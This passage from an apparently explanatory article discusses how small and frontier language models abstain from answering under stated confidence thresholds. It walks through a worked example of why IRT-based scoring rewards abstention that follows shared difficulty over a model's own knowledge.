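The models might have failed because they had no usable estimate of their chances of being correct, so Moon supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the rule. The average was 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires. The final version of OLMo 3 responded to the stated probability, but its cut-off moved too little as the threshold changed. It was as likely to answer as to abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 0.5,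 and at 68% when the threshold was 0.9.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, with 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about questions without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points. So their ability to apply a threshold to a given number didn't mean they applied it to their own uncertainty.

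Moon also showed that the models had information they weren't using. He asked each small model whether its own answer was correct, converted the probability of "true" into an estimated chance of being right, and applied the threshold to that estimate outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The external method needs questions with known answers to convert the probabilities, and the conversion doesn't always work on a different set of questions. When Moon based the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the method did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.75.

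Frontier models seem to be more responsive to the stated threshold. According to Moon, the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as it rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

### What an IRT verdict would credit or blame

An abstention can thus depend on a model's knowledge of itself, on a general sense of difficulty and on the choice of threshold, and IRT treats the three very differently. Suppose a test has 500 easy questions with a P of 0.8 and 500 hard ones with a P of 0.3. Suppose also that three models each know exactly 400 of the easy facts and 150 of the hard ones, and never guess correctly. The answer threshold is 0.5, so a wrong answer loses one point.

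| How the model decides | Declined | Known facts it declined | Over-abstentions according to IRT | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By shared difficulty, with the right threshold | 500 hard | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| By its own knowledge | 100 easy, 350 hard | 0 | 100 | 550 |
| By shared difficulty, with a threshold of 0.9 | All 1,000 | 550 | 500 | 0 |

IRT marks every decision of the model that follows shared difficulty as correct, because that model uses the same information as IRT. The model that follows its own knowledge makes no mistakes and has the highest score, yet IRT marks it wrong for declining 100 easy questions that it couldn't answer. IRT faults the third model most, and this is correct, since the model would have gained 300 points by answering the easy questions. Judging single abstentions with IRT therefore rewards following shared difficulty, detects a threshold that is far too strict,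 and penalizes a model for following its own knowledge whenever that differs from the average.

The earlier rate calculation avoids this problem. It adds up P over all 1,000 questions, which gives 550, and subtracts the number of right answers. The results are 150, 0 and 550, exactly the number of known facts each model declined. But the calculation doesn't show why a model declined them. The 150 could equally come from a model whose abstentions follow its own knowledge closely but are slightly too frequent.

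The studies suggest that the models they tested were closer to the first and third rows than to the second, so IRT would have misjudged them less often than it would a model with good self-knowledge. This may change, because models can get evidence about their own performance by attempting a question first, as the reasoning models did when they worked through MathBench problems before judging whether they could solve them. A model that does the same before abstaining will decline more of the questions that only it finds hard.
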